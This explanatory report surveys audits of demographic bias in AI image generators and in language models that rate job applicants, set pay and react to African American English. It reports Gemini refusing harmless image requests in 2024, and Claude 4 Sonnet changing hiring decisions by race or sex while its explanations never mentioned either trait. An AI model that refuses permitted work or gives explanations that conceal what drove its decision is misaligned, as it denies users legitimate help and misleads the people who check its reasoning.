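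Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, it also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. An employer in Connecticut could therefore benefit from showing its tests to a court, whereas an employer in New York mostly takes a risk by publishing its own.

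## 2022 to 2026: how image and language models portray groups

Auditors can measure bias in an image generator only by counting who appears in its pictures, of engineers for example, and comparing the counts with a benchmark. They can't calculate a selection-rate ratio because the generator doesn't accept or reject anyone. Researchers have made such comparisons many times since 2022, when Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, was released. Their conclusions depend heavily on which benchmark they use.

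### Why a generator can exaggerate its data

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures. It produces pictures that could plausibly have the user's prompt as a caption. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" does not mention sex, but the picture has to show someone, so the program fills in a likely person.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the program's pictures with its training data for 62 occupations. They measured exaggeration as

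exaggeration = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so the exaggeration was 15 percentage points. The average across occupations was 12.6 points.

Much of this came from the way people write captions. About 60% of the captions stated the person's sex, and they did so more often when it was unusual for the job. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. If 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, the captions that don't mention sex cover about 6 women and 56 men, so women make up about 10% of that group instead of 20%.

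A prompt that leaves out sex resembles those captions. Among the training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention sex, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. When the researchers counted only captions that left out sex and were worded like the prompts, the average exaggeration fell from 12.6 points to 4.4. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.7. The program was therefore mostly reproducing its data. Some exaggeration remained unexplained for all four prompts, with more for two of them than for the others. The study did not cover race.

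Settings can narrow the variety further. A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favors the most likely next word. If the model would write about a man 80% of the time and a woman 20%, the odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so 94% of the people will be men. In image generators, raising the guidance setting makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied. Gupta and Brown (2026) warn in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that changing guidance can substantially affect who appears.

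### What to compare the pictures with

The verdict on those generated engineers, 10% of whom were women, changes with the standard:

| Standard | Women | Verdict on the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few women |
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 15 points too few |
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% | 6 points too few |
| Training pictures whose captions don't mention sex | 10% | No difference |

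Comparing a model's pictures with its training data can show whether the model added a skew of its own. For pictures of occupations, workforce statistics are the natural standard for representation bias because they show whether the pictures are accurate. Equal shares for each group make more sense as the standard for a prompt like "a person", which names no job.

Workforce statistics have limits too. They describe who does a job now, not who should, and their job categories don't always match the prompt. According to Gupta and Brown, women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and "cleaner" in a prompt could mean either.

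### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Two audits from 2023 set the pattern for later work. According to Gupta and Brown, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 depicted occupations according to old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and other generators on 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images.

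Gupta and Brown then tested whether newer versions had improved. They generated 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five wordings of the prompt. Half of the occupations were historically male and half historically female. If the pictures had matched the US workforce, about 50% would have shown men. The actual share was 76%:

| Version | Men, all 20 occupations | Men, historically female occupations |
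|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | not given |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | not given |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 65.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 45.2% |

Exaggerated stereotypes explain only some of this. Women are 48% of US scientists but were at most 18% of the generated ones. However, 35% to 42% of the generated nurses were men, compared with 13% in the workforce. A program that only exaggerated stereotypes would have drawn almost no male nurses. These programs also seem to have drawn men by default, even in jobs done mostly by women. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, women were 17% of the generated teachers, compared with 74% of real ones.

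The newest version improved most on jobs such as teaching and social work, where it showed men and women about equally often. But 98% of the pilots it showed were men, compared with 80% to 88% in earlier versions, which had slightly overrepresented women (9% of real pilots).

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) reached a milder conclusion about five image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Four of the five showed a smaller share of men in technical jobs than German employment statistics did, and the study found no general exaggeration of gender gaps. However, it compared broad sectors, so opposite errors about individual jobs could cancel out. The share of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces that software labeled white rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

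### Software that labels the faces

A generated person has no actual sex or race, so these studies measure how the person looks to an observer, usually another program. That program may have its own biases. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, found products that often mistook darker-skinned women for men.

Errors like that would inflate the share of men. If a program mislabeled 20% of women and no men, an even split would come out as 60% men. To turn an even split into Gupta and Brown's 76%, their program would have had to mislabel more than half of the women. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the program on 48, so the overall finding probably holds. Results near 50% for a single occupation are much less certain, and the check was too small to show whether the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

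People also disagree about such faces. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, researchers generated 100 pictures of financial managers with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked 30 people to classify each by race and sex. By majority vote, 85% were white men. Agreement among the observers was 0.61, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Newer commercial generators

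Most of the occupation audits cover older programs that anyone can download. In a small side test, Gupta and Brown asked OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for 20 pictures of each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of the programmers it depicted, compared with at least 97% in every version of Stable Diffusion, but all of the construction workers it depicted were men.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with two later products, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The prompts named no occupation. The table gives the share of pictures that software labeled as women:

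| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Both products were badly skewed compared with an equal split between women and men, but in opposite directions. An auditor who pooled their outputs would have found 62% women and missed most of the skew. Changing one word in the prompt also reversed the majority in OpenAI's product, so testing a single prompt can mislead.

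The software labeled about 96% of the faces from each product as white. Gemini's faces had noticeably darker skin on average, though Balestrio suggests that this came partly from the blush and other make-up on the many women in its images.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including the still newer GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The main prompts stated each person's race or nationality, sex and job, so those pictures show how a generator portrays a group when asked for it, not whom it shows by default. The researchers scored the faces with software trained to predict how attractive a face looks to people. On both main measures, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black faces.

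The scoring software might favor white faces, so the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black faces in the photographs and 0.61 higher in the generated pictures. On the other measure, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.74. Because the gaps were larger in the generated pictures, the software's bias can't easily explain all of the difference there. But its scores matched human ratings only moderately well, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain.

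### Invented workers in text

Language models also generate fictional people, for example when a designer asks for a typical customer or a writer asks for a character. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.5 million such personas from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, covering 41 US occupations. They prompted the models for a profile of someone in a given job, including the person's sex and ethnicity.

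The models tended to give everyone in a job the same sex. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave the same sex to every persona, and GPT-4 to 99% of them. Each request was separate, so a user who asked for one nurse or one electrician would not have noticed the pattern, which appears only across many answers.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most personas were of the opposite sex to most real workers. In 20 of those, the model made most personas women in a mainly male job. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce figures used in the study. Stable Diffusion underrepresented women, who made up only 3% to 4% of its engineers. The researchers suggest that efforts to increase diversity overcorrected some of the language models.

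The personas also differed from the real workforce by race. On average, white personas were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black personas by 9, while Hispanic personas were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian personas by 12. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, although its overall racial variety was close to that of the real workforce.

Part of the white shortfall may come from labeling, because the official figures can count one worker as both white and Hispanic, while fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label. Labeling can't explain the Black shortfall as easily, and nine points is a large drop for a much smaller group. Black personas were nearly absent from many occupations and remained common only in a few, such as security guard and bus driver.

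An equal portrayal can also be false. Three of the four models typically gave men and women the same salary, but in the occupations the researchers could compare, the median pay gap between real men and women was $7,592 a year.

### Younger women, older men

Counting the women and men in images can miss differences in how each group appears. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women looked younger than men on every platform, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

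The researchers also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names that suggested similar ages and ethnic backgrounds. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. A model's false portrayal of women and men can thus become an input to decisions about them.

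### Gemini's pictures of February 2024

A developer can try to correct a skewed image generator by changing its training, or by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts without telling the user. The second method takes little work but is crude. A rule that adds a random ethnicity to every request for a person works for football players but produces historically inaccurate images of German soldiers from 1943.

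At the start of February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini chatbot for generating pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the program seemed to refuse to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures in which white people were often downplayed or left out. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

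Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published an explanation the next day, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any group. He did not say whether the tuning included hidden changes to users' prompts.

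Critics argued that the errors were more than technical and that Google had put a social goal ahead of accuracy. The inaccurate images and the refusals should be judged separately. Showing varied football players is defensible under any standard that allows variety, but showing a Black Nazi soldier misrepresents history. Refusing a request for a white family while accepting the same request for a Black one would be demographic discrimination, and a swap test on the prompt would detect it.

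### The order on ideological neutrality

President Trump cited similar examples in his executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It describes one AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. It attributes this behavior to the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

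The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy first. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can meet the disclosure requirement by sharing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for shutting the system down.

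The order does not regulate private sales, and it covers image generators only if agencies decide to extend the principles to them. It also leaves unclear whether a developer would break the neutrality principle by adjusting a model that makes nearly all scientists men so that it shows 48% women. The adjustment would make the output more accurate, but it would also deliberately change how the model represents the sexes. Leaving the skew alone would probably not break the principle, because nobody built it in on purpose.

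Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and other parts of a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause around the end of September (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon sent its own guidance to purchasing officials in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

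### What harm a picture does

Disparate treatment and disparate impact both concern decisions and practices that affect someone, so neither helps much when a person only sees a skewed picture. The main argument that such pictures cause harm is that they affect the beliefs of people who later make decisions or who are choosing a career. Van der Linden and her colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to imagine themselves in a profession if they do not see people like themselves in it.

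Guilbeault and colleagues tested the effect on beliefs in an experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making the same estimates. Control participants guessed that people in jobs they considered mostly female were 2.2 years younger than people in jobs they considered mostly male. The age gap was 0.8 years wider among participants who had uploaded pictures of occupations, comparing jobs they illustrated with a woman to jobs they illustrated with a man.

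The participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have picked a picture to match. Assigning the pictures at random would have avoided this problem. The pictures also came from a search engine, not an image generator. An earlier paper, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), likewise concludes that the growth of online images is making gender bias worse.

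Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer-service job. Some of the profiles carried ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. Every participant also saw the same twelve real candidates mixed in with these profiles. Participants who saw the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

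The researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, which earlier raters scored at 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Typical generated faces might have a smaller effect or none. The experiment covered one job and one session, and it did not test whether skewed pictures of one race or sex hurt real applicants from that group.

Personas could do harm without changing anyone's beliefs. Companies already use them in product development, according to van der Linden and colleagues. A company that used them to plan a product for bus drivers, librarians and biologists would be designing for a workforce unlike the real one, and could easily overlook the Black workers whom the models leave out.

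## 2023 to 2026: language models judging applicants by name

An employer can ask a general-purpose language model to rate applicants without giving it any records of past hiring, so managers can't pass on their prejudices through the target, as the selectors at St George's did. But a language model learns associations with names from its training text. Its developer then adjusts its answers in a second stage called post-training, partly to correct biases. Either stage could cause an applicant's name to affect the model's rating.

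Since 2023, researchers have used swap tests to check whether language models judge applicants by name. Their results differ in both direction and size, partly because they asked the question in different ways.

### Conflicting results in 2024

Three Bloomberg reporters put demographically distinctive names on equally qualified résumés and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rank them 1,000 times. According to FlowingData's *racial bias in openai gpt resume rankings* (2024), the model ranked some groups' names first so much more often than others that it would have failed standard benchmarks for job discrimination. The Business of Fashion reported that Black names were the least likely to rank first for a financial analyst job, while the names of Asian women and white men usually did better.

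Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a whole document into a list of numbers, so a program can shortlist the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job description. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often than those with Black names in 85% of the tests, and significantly less often in 9%. When the researchers compared only men's names, résumés with white names were selected more often in every test.

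Those percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure how large the gaps were. The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would face, but the second suggests that much of the penalty against Black names came from their rarity in the training text, which would make it a form of representation bias.

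Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found that language models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones. They took the résumés and interview answers of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and changed names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The racial gaps were smaller in two models from the French company Mistral.

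The pattern persisted when the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, with résumés alone, and with an instruction to follow the EEOC's guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

Bloomberg and Gaebler's team reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5. Bloomberg asked it to rank several candidates for corporate jobs, while Gaebler's team had it rate one teaching applicant at a time.

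### Black women and Black men

Separate averages for race and sex can hide a penalty that affects only one combination of the two. Jiafu An and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names, experience, education and skills, and had five models score them out of 100. Their own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives these results for GPT-3.5:

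| Applicant | Score compared with a white man |
|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.379 |
| White woman | +0.223 |
| Black man | −0.303 |

With equal numbers of women and men, the average is +0.04 for Black applicants and +0.11 for white applicants, a difference of only 0.07 points. An auditor who looked only at race would almost miss the 0.3-point penalty for Black men.

Even small differences on a 100-point scale can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to any cut-off. If an employer advanced only applicants who scored at least 80, about 35% of the total, Black men's chances of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

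All five models gave women higher scores. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in health care.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether newer models behave differently from older ones. They copied the design of the large field experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters ran on human recruiters. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of applicants, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

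GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favored the applicant with the white name in 953 of these and the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap (McNemar's test). The field experiment found almost the same gap, 2.1 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names:

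| Model | Gap in points | Names favored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | White |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 | Black |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.04 | Black |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | Black |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | Black |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.40 | Black, but weak evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | Black, but weak evidence |
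| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.14 | No clear gap |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not given | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | not given | No clear gap |

The evidence for Grok and Gemini is weak because their gaps are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

Results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models with results favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap.

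Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Based on the 3-point gap, it favored the Black name in about 2,180 of these and the white name in about 1,460. Names therefore seem to have affected its decisions far more often than the gap alone shows, but most of these effects canceled out between the races.

The claim that the bias reversed rests on one test of a single older model, GPT-3.5, and other tests of that model gave different results. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favored women and minorities, and An and colleagues found that it favored women of both races. The teams asked the model different questions and may have used different versions of it. There is much stronger evidence that recent models seldom favor white names in this kind of test.

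Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and that developers later improved their methods. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the study of Texas teachers, also suggests that post-training caused the gaps it found. Neither team tested this, which a researcher could do by giving the same résumés to one model before and after post-training. A model's age alone does not explain the results, because Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in the table and Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released only four months later, had almost none.

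### Five current models and 36 comparisons

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined whether the form of the question could explain such disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

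The study used 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and two whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3. The applications were based on 12 invented profiles in each field, with names that signaled sex and one of four racial groups. The models rated some applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on others, and ranked others in sets of four.

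The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing four groups against a reference group in three fields and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two of the 36 tests would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the differences was significant, and the reversal did not appear.

### What a null result can exclude

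A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no gap or that the test was too small to find one. The confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably consistent with the data, helps distinguish the two.

In hiring, the five models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than white names on average. The interval runs from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of one point in either direction. A single model could still have a gap that large. If Qwen favored Black names by 1.04 points, as in Gao's test, and the other four models had no gap, the average would be about 0.2 points in their favor, at the edge of the interval.

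The first ranking results were much less informative. Black names ranked 0.03 positions better than white names in hiring, but the interval ran from 0.15 positions worse to 0.20 better. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 positions, for Asian names, and the hiring test could easily have missed an effect that small.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected more hiring rankings, which ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties larger than 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so a penalty as large as the one in the charity study remains possible in those two fields. For ratings, they could rule out an advantage as large as the charity study's in all three fields. But Black applicants' hiring ratings were still 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which is consistent with a small real advantage.

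The researchers also tested whether their method could detect a bias they had introduced. They altered triage rankings to disadvantage one group by 0.50 positions, and the analysis estimated 0.48. When they introduced gaps of 0.05 or 0.10, about the size of the disputed effects, the method could not reliably distinguish them from zero.

### Being listed first

A candidate's position in the prompt mattered about as much as any demographic difference in this study. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions better, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

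Order can matter far more when an older model chooses between two candidates. In the tests reported in *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini, choosing between a woman and a man, picked the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku picked the candidate in its favored position 84.3% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 72.3% of the time.

An auditor who always lists the white name first can easily mistake this effect for racial bias. Running every comparison in both orders removes the problem from the audit. An employer would have to do the same with real applicants, or the order in which their files arrived could influence who gets an interview.

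### When the model recognizes the test

A request to compare four identical résumés under names associated with four different races looks like a test of racial bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had given them earlier and asked what the requests were for, the models identified such comparisons as fairness or bias tests in 89% of open-ended answers and in all multiple-choice answers.

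The models ranked all four candidates equally in every one of these obvious tests. They also gave ties every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties in the obvious tests do not show that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when the qualifications are the same, so this kind of test reveals nothing about how a model would choose between candidates whose qualifications differ.

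The researchers disguised other tests by giving the four candidates different qualifications. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each level of quality and in each position. When the models answered in their own words, only 2% of their answers identified these as fairness tests. When they chose from a list, they picked that answer 70% of the time, but they also picked it for 74% of comparisons that had no racial difference. The list had suggested the answer, so recognition rates depend heavily on how the researcher asks. The ranking results in the previous section all come from disguised tests.

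A test that shows the model one application at a time is less obvious, since there is no twin on the page.

### Realistic prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had shown in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that some older models could pass a simple bias test but fail when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

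In the simple test, instructions not to discriminate reduced the gaps between groups almost to zero. The researchers then kept those instructions and added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favor of Black and female candidates. When the researchers added text from Meta's careers page, one Mistral model's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11, and the racial gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points.

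Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers removed the praise of diversity from Meta's page, although that language had seemed a likely cause. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that removed a gap in one test will do so for the next job.

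Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and found that its written explanations never mentioned either trait. A recruiter reading these explanations would find no sign of discrimination, but a swap test would reveal it.

When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group, the models also favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege the opposite about Morehouse, though the researchers tested different models.

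The remedy that worked best changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts about white people and prompts about Black people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race. They then moved every new résumé to the midpoint along that direction:

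new numbers = old numbers − (position − midpoint) × direction

If prompts about one group average 4 along this direction and prompts about the other average 2, the correction moves a résumé at 4.5 to the midpoint, 3. The rest of the model's representation of the applicant stays the same. A similar correction for sex ran at the same time.

The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1, including those caused by colleges. The four corrected models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The correction requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that reaches a model only through a company's website can't make it.

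These results do not contradict those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer models with plainer prompts. Nobody has yet shown whether adding a company description would produce gaps in those models too.

### A different answer about pay

Models that favor women for interviews can still suggest paying them less. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models three separate questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and they usually rated the women better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. The gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar.

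Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, studied pay in more detail. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once acting as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

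The male and female versions also differed in more than names. The researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", to imitate the way people often describe them. To separate the two effects, they took 300 résumés and combined each type of name with each type of description. These are the effects on salary for four of the models in the role of ordinary recruiter:

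| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-style description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |

The negative figure for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. In the role of senior expert, only Llama was still clearly affected by the name, title and pronouns, but the descriptions affected all four models.

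The effect of the name, title and pronouns is demographic discrimination. The descriptions could lead to proxy discrimination if real women and men write about themselves differently. Wilson and Caliskan cite evidence that women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed".

Keita and colleagues tested mostly older models, including GPT-3.5, so their study does not show whether the newest models also suggest lower pay for women. They also did not ask the models to decide whether to hire or reject applicants.

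### Do people follow a biased recommendation?

Employers often say that software only advises and a person decides. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues tested how well this arrangement protects against bias. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favored candidates of a particular race.

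People who saw no AI recommendations, or saw ones without a racial preference, chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

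The participants were not filling real jobs, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired may be more careful. The simulated preferences could also be much stronger than the gaps of one to three points that Gao and colleagues measured. A reviewer who copied recommendations with gaps that small would add only a small bias to any one decision, but the same model may advise thousands of employers.

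## 2024 to 2026: language models that respond to neighbourhood and dialect

Most recent language models treat applicants with Black and white names about equally or slightly favor those with Black names. But how applicants write and where they live can also be clues to their race, and researchers who tested these signals found much larger gaps than those for names.

### The same tweet in two dialects

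African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, it uses "be" for things that happen regularly, as in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested what language models associate with people who write this way. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, and a second set of tweets in both dialects whose content did not match. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and measured how likely each model was to continue with various adjectives.

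The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked the dialect to words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any that Americans had given for Black people in surveys going back to 1933. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, including "brilliant".

Dialect also affected which jobs the models matched to people. The models linked standard English to occupations such as professor and economist, and African American English to occupations such as cook, guard and singer. The strength of an occupation's link to the dialect was only loosely related to the occupation's prestige, accounting for about 19% of the variation.

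In an imaginary trial, the models had to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When asked to sentence defendants who had committed first-degree murder to life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. No court would decide a case this way, and the models were not weighing evidence when they convicted most defendants over irrelevant tweets. The test shows that dialect can change a model's verdict, but not how large the effect would be in a case with real evidence.

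Post-training seems to have improved only what the models said openly about race. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the question named the group, but the rating of the adjectives linked to the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and train against it, but that the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

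### Newer models

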